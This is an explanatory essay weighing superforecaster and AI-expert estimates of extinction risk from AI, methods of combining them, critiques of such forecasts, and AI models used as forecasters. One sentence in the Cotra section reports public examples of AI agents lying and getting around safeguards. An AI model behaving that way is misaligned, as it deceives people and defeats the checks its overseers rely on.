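Someone who needs a figure for the risk of extinction from AI, but can't spend years studying the question, could use the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, choose a number in between, or decide that no such number is good enough to act on. Each of these choices has serious defenders.

### The case for the superforecasters

One argument for giving the superforecasters' estimate more weight is that they earned their title by making accurate forecasts on hundreds of questions, whereas AI experts can have long careers without anyone scoring their forecasts. The superforecasters were also less likely to have chosen their work out of fear of AI. On this view, these advantages outweigh the AI experts' greater knowledge of the subject.

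In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given that new discoveries could help someone engineer a pandemic. His answer depends on which group's forecasts he uses. If the XPT's biological experts are right, faster science is harmful as long as the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of humanity's present welfare, and many people would accept that it is. The threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years if the superforecasters are right.

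Clancy sides with the superforecasters for three reasons, and most of his reasoning also applies to AI. One reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the fifth of superforecasters who did best at this task said 0.4%, and the fifth who did worst said 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks the good predictors probably understood the opposing arguments best, though people with low estimates could also have scored well by assuming that others agreed with them.

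He also noticed that participants who worried more about AI worried more about unrelated dangers. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. This suggests that one side is biased about disasters in general, and Clancy thinks it is more likely to be the worried side. Someone who is too pessimistic about disasters has a reason to become an expert on them, but Clancy sees no reason why excessive optimism would help anyone succeed in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters also lose points when their optimism is wrong. This last argument is weaker for rare disasters, because a forecaster who always underestimates one-in-a-thousand events will rarely lose points for it.

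His third reason is the record of experts on somewhat similar questions. In a 2023 study of development programmes, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at predicting the programmes' effects two to nine years ahead, but superforecasters were better at judging how uncertain they should be. In a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently only one. Clancy calls this evidence scant, and the second example is particularly weak, because even if 2.75 was the right number to expect, there was about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

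Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts are not. But the superforecasters' record comes from short-range questions about familiar kinds of events, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to an unprecedented event decades away. Their defenders can reply that AI experts have no tested record on such events either. If short-range accuracy is irrelevant, the case for the superforecasters is weaker, but that is no reason to prefer the experts.

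### The case for the AI experts

In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger explained why someone might trust the experts more. Superforecasters proved their accuracy in fairly ordinary times. If AI is changing the world so quickly that only people at the frontier can keep up, it makes sense to defer to them.

The XPT's experts predicted AI progress better than its superforecasters, who underestimated it. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have continued to underestimate it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Forecasting techniques that work well in almost every other field seem to fail for AI, though Alexander says that some forecasting researchers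 don't think there is a problem.

Superforecasters have also moved towards the experts' view of how important AI will be. In LEAP's first survey, the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade". By the eighth survey, in spring 2026, it was "technology of the century", according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Over the same period, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%, so the experts had been underestimating AI too, but they started closer to where both groups ended up.

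None of this shows whether the experts are right about extinction. They could be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether people will be able to control it. Many of them were also worried before they became experts.

The way forecasts changed during the XPT also counts somewhat against the AI experts. Karger said in the same interview that when participants first forecast alone, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. If the experts had much better reasons for their estimates, one would expect the superforecasters to have moved more, and upwards. Karger gave the change little weight, because the experts' estimates were still roughly ten times as high and news during the tournament might have reassured them. The superforecasters' median moved away from the experts', so the groups weren't simply persuading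 each other.

A defender of the experts could argue that the same fall counts in their favour, because good forecasters also lower their estimates when they hear good counterarguments. Even after halving their estimate, the experts still put the risk at 3%.

### Combining the two

People who find both cases partly convincing may want a number in between. The simplest is the arithmetic mean of the two medians, which is 1.69%, or about 1.7%. Another is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.38% is odds of 0.00381 to 1, and 3% is odds of 0.0309 to 1. The square root of their product is

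√(0.00381 × 0.0309) ≈ 0.0109

Converting these odds back gives a probability of about 1.1%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense when each number would be correct in a different possible world. Suppose that either AI is easy to control, in which case the risk is 0.38%, or it is hard to control, in which case the risk is 3%. If w is the probability that it is hard to control, the overall risk is

w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%

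If w is 50%, the combined estimate is 1.7%. Clancy favors the superforecasters three to one, which makes w 25% and the risk about 1.0%. That is still nearly three times the superforecasters' own estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the experts are right. An estimate below 0.5% requires being more than 95% sure that the superforecasters are right.

The geometric mean makes more sense when both groups are interpreting the same evidence and their estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Samotsvety (2024) used a geometric mean to combine four members' estimates of the chance of a third world war, which were 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The result was 15%, while an ordinary average would have been 18%.

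Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that ordinary averages are misleading when estimates vary by several orders of magnitude. He took the geometric mean of many synthetic forecasts and got a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an AGI that escapes human control. One reader questioned this method. As the reader understood the results, there was a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%. If so, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk (7.6% × 35%), so 1.6% must be too low.

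The arithmetic mean of the XPT medians, 1.7%, is the better estimate if the groups have different theories of how AI will turn out and one theory is roughly right. The geometric mean, 1.1%, is better if they mostly agree about the facts but have trouble turning a vague impression into a small number. Both explanations are probably partly true, so there is no strong reason to choose 1.1% over 1.7%.

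Any average also assumes that the answer lies between the two estimates, but it may not. Suppose both groups had started at 0.026%, the estimate Laplace's rule gives from humanity's history, and had then raised their estimates because of completely separate evidence. Combining all the evidence should then give roughly 30%. If both groups had instead started at 50% and lowered their estimates because of completely separate evidence, combining it should give about 0.01%. An average is reasonable only if the groups relied on mostly the same evidence. The XPT's participants probably did, after months of reading each other's arguments, but their starting estimates may have been very different.

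Karger resisted giving each group a weight and settling somewhere in the middle. He said the results hadn't changed his own beliefs about the risks much. If people handle tiny probabilities badly, he said, both groups' medians could be far too high. On the other hand, the most worried experts may have stayed out of the tournament because they were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours on forecasts. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

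Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, replied that people sometimes need a number for a calculation, as Clancy did, and can't form their own view on every risk. For them, an average is a sensible starting point, but they should also redo the calculation with each group's estimate.

### The case for trusting neither

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't use any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

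A forecaster can base an estimate on how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but there are no similar events for AI. We can't learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also use a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Otherwise, the forecaster must ask people to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.

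They also point out that the XPT's participants still disagreed widely after months of debate. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Averaging such estimates doesn't help if most of the participants share the same bias.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to answer about a trillion questions before the one who always gives the true probability had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. So a forecaster could greatly overestimate rare risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from their Brier scores.

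A differently designed test would need far fewer than a trillion questions. The number is that large because the forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. If every true probability were also below 1%, about 800 would do. Researchers could run a test of that size with questions about rare accidents and diseases. But detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would take about eight million questions, and forecasters who do well on rare diseases might not do well on AI.

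Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, partly because worried people are more likely to enter both AI research and forecasting. They also expect published estimates to influence later ones. If FRI again pays people to predict one another's forecasts, the easiest strategy will be to repeat the 2022 medians.

They object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to academics or companies making them. They think a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. Their example is a ban on companies releasing AI models openly, which would definitely disadvantage some people to prevent a speculative harm.

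The argument that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy is weaker when a government has to decide either way. A government that leaves AI companies alone for this reason is still assuming that the risk is small enough to accept, and it has no better evidence for that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments make the same assumption about an alien invasion, and that they have to start from some default.

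Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more sympathetic to the demand for solid evidence than most people who are as worried about AI as she is. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative, because people are biased and need rules that everyone can check. She thinks governments that relaxed their standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully. But strict standards also make science slow to reach conclusions. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus.

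Cotra writes that in the case of AI, these norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed". One of her examples is a METR randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra still hopes for a scientific consensus in time to support serious technical standards. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying and getting around safeguards, and they should have more to study as AI rapidly improves.

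Arrhenius is a slightly unfair example, because people remember the speculative warnings that came true and forget most of the others. But Cotra's argument doesn't depend on most such warnings being right. If waiting for proof could be fatal, even a fairly small chance that the warnings are right is a reason to gather evidence quickly.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) doubts that swapping estimates of the chance of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. People make predictions for many reasons besides helping someone decide, such as getting attention or making small talk. Even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful, and he gives the example of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

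The XPT avoids some of this, because participants also had to explain what they thought would happen. Asking for numbers can also uncover disagreements that are hard to notice from how people describe their views. Lina Khan, for example, called herself an optimist, but her estimate was 15%.

### AI models as a third kind of forecaster

By 2026, AI systems were another possible source of estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions use regularly updated data, such as share prices, and others come from prediction websites. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. On the questions from prediction websites, Cassi's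 system ranked above the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. It also notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

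Forecasters can score very well by copying market prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been given. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

AI may still forecast well despite these criticisms. Alexander also cites AI's results in the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting contest, and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They are still worse than top superforecasters at predicting what would happen if some other event occurred first. There is also almost no data on human extinction, and many of the superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought AI did best on questions with plenty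 of data and struggled on those with little.

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. The table compares AIRO's first forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe with those from the XPT.

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models on AIRO, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
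| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI models' estimates were higher than the 5% that LEAP's experts gave for 2100, and almost identical to those of the XPT's AI experts. This is weak support for the experts, even though the models have no career or reputation at stake, because their training text probably included the XPT's results and many other published estimates of AI risk. If a model gives 12% because experts did, treating its estimate as a separate opinion counts the experts twice.

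Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found in *Scalable Delphi* that panels of language models can give risk estimates close to those of human experts. In one comparison, the models' estimates differed less from a human panel's than two human panels' estimates differed from each other. The models are therefore useful for estimating in minutes what experts would say, but the similarity also suggests that they may add little evidence of their own.

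The four models aren't very independent of one another, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard changes as new information comes in, and Harford gives its figure for 2050 as less than 5%.

AI models and superforecasters are about equally accurate on ordinary short-range questions, yet the models' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the XPT superforecasters'. Some of that difference may come from the four years between the forecasts, but forecasters with good short-range records can clearly give very different estimates for 2100. Short-range accuracy is therefore weak evidence of accuracy about long-range risks, and neither group's record settles whose estimate deserves more weight.

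AIRO may be more useful for smaller harms, such as incidents that kill 100,000 people or cause $220 billion in damage. Some of these could happen within a few years, so researchers will be able to check the forecasts.

### What depends on the choice

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger advised checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 3% instead of 0.3%. If it wouldn't, the decision-maker doesn't need to work out which group is right. If it would, they should be less confident in the decision.

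The choice between superforecasters and experts matters little for deciding where to spend some extra money. In surveys before and after the XPT, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion among the risks, assuming nobody was spending anything on them yet. AI again got the largest share, except in the superforecasters' second survey, where it fell behind nuclear weapons. The superforecasters may have thought nuclear weapons deserved more money in total, but that AI was getting too little at the time.

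The case for some regulation may not depend on the gap either. Karger wondered whether the two sides would agree on policies such as making AI companies legally liable for harm, even though their estimates were ten times apart. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Both groups also thought AI would probably cause a major accident or attack by 2050, which is a reason for safety rules whatever the risk of extinction.

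The choice matters much more for a decision with a large, definite downside, such as delaying advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but that ten million people would die whom treatments designed with AI could have saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent 24 million expected deaths on the experts' estimate of 3%, but only 3 million on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, so it would be worthwhile only on the experts' estimate. Averaging the two doesn't settle the decision, because the result depends on the kind of average. With the arithmetic mean, 1.7%, the delay would prevent about 13.5 million expected deaths, which is more than it would cause, but with the geometric mean, 1.1%, it would prevent fewer than 9 million.
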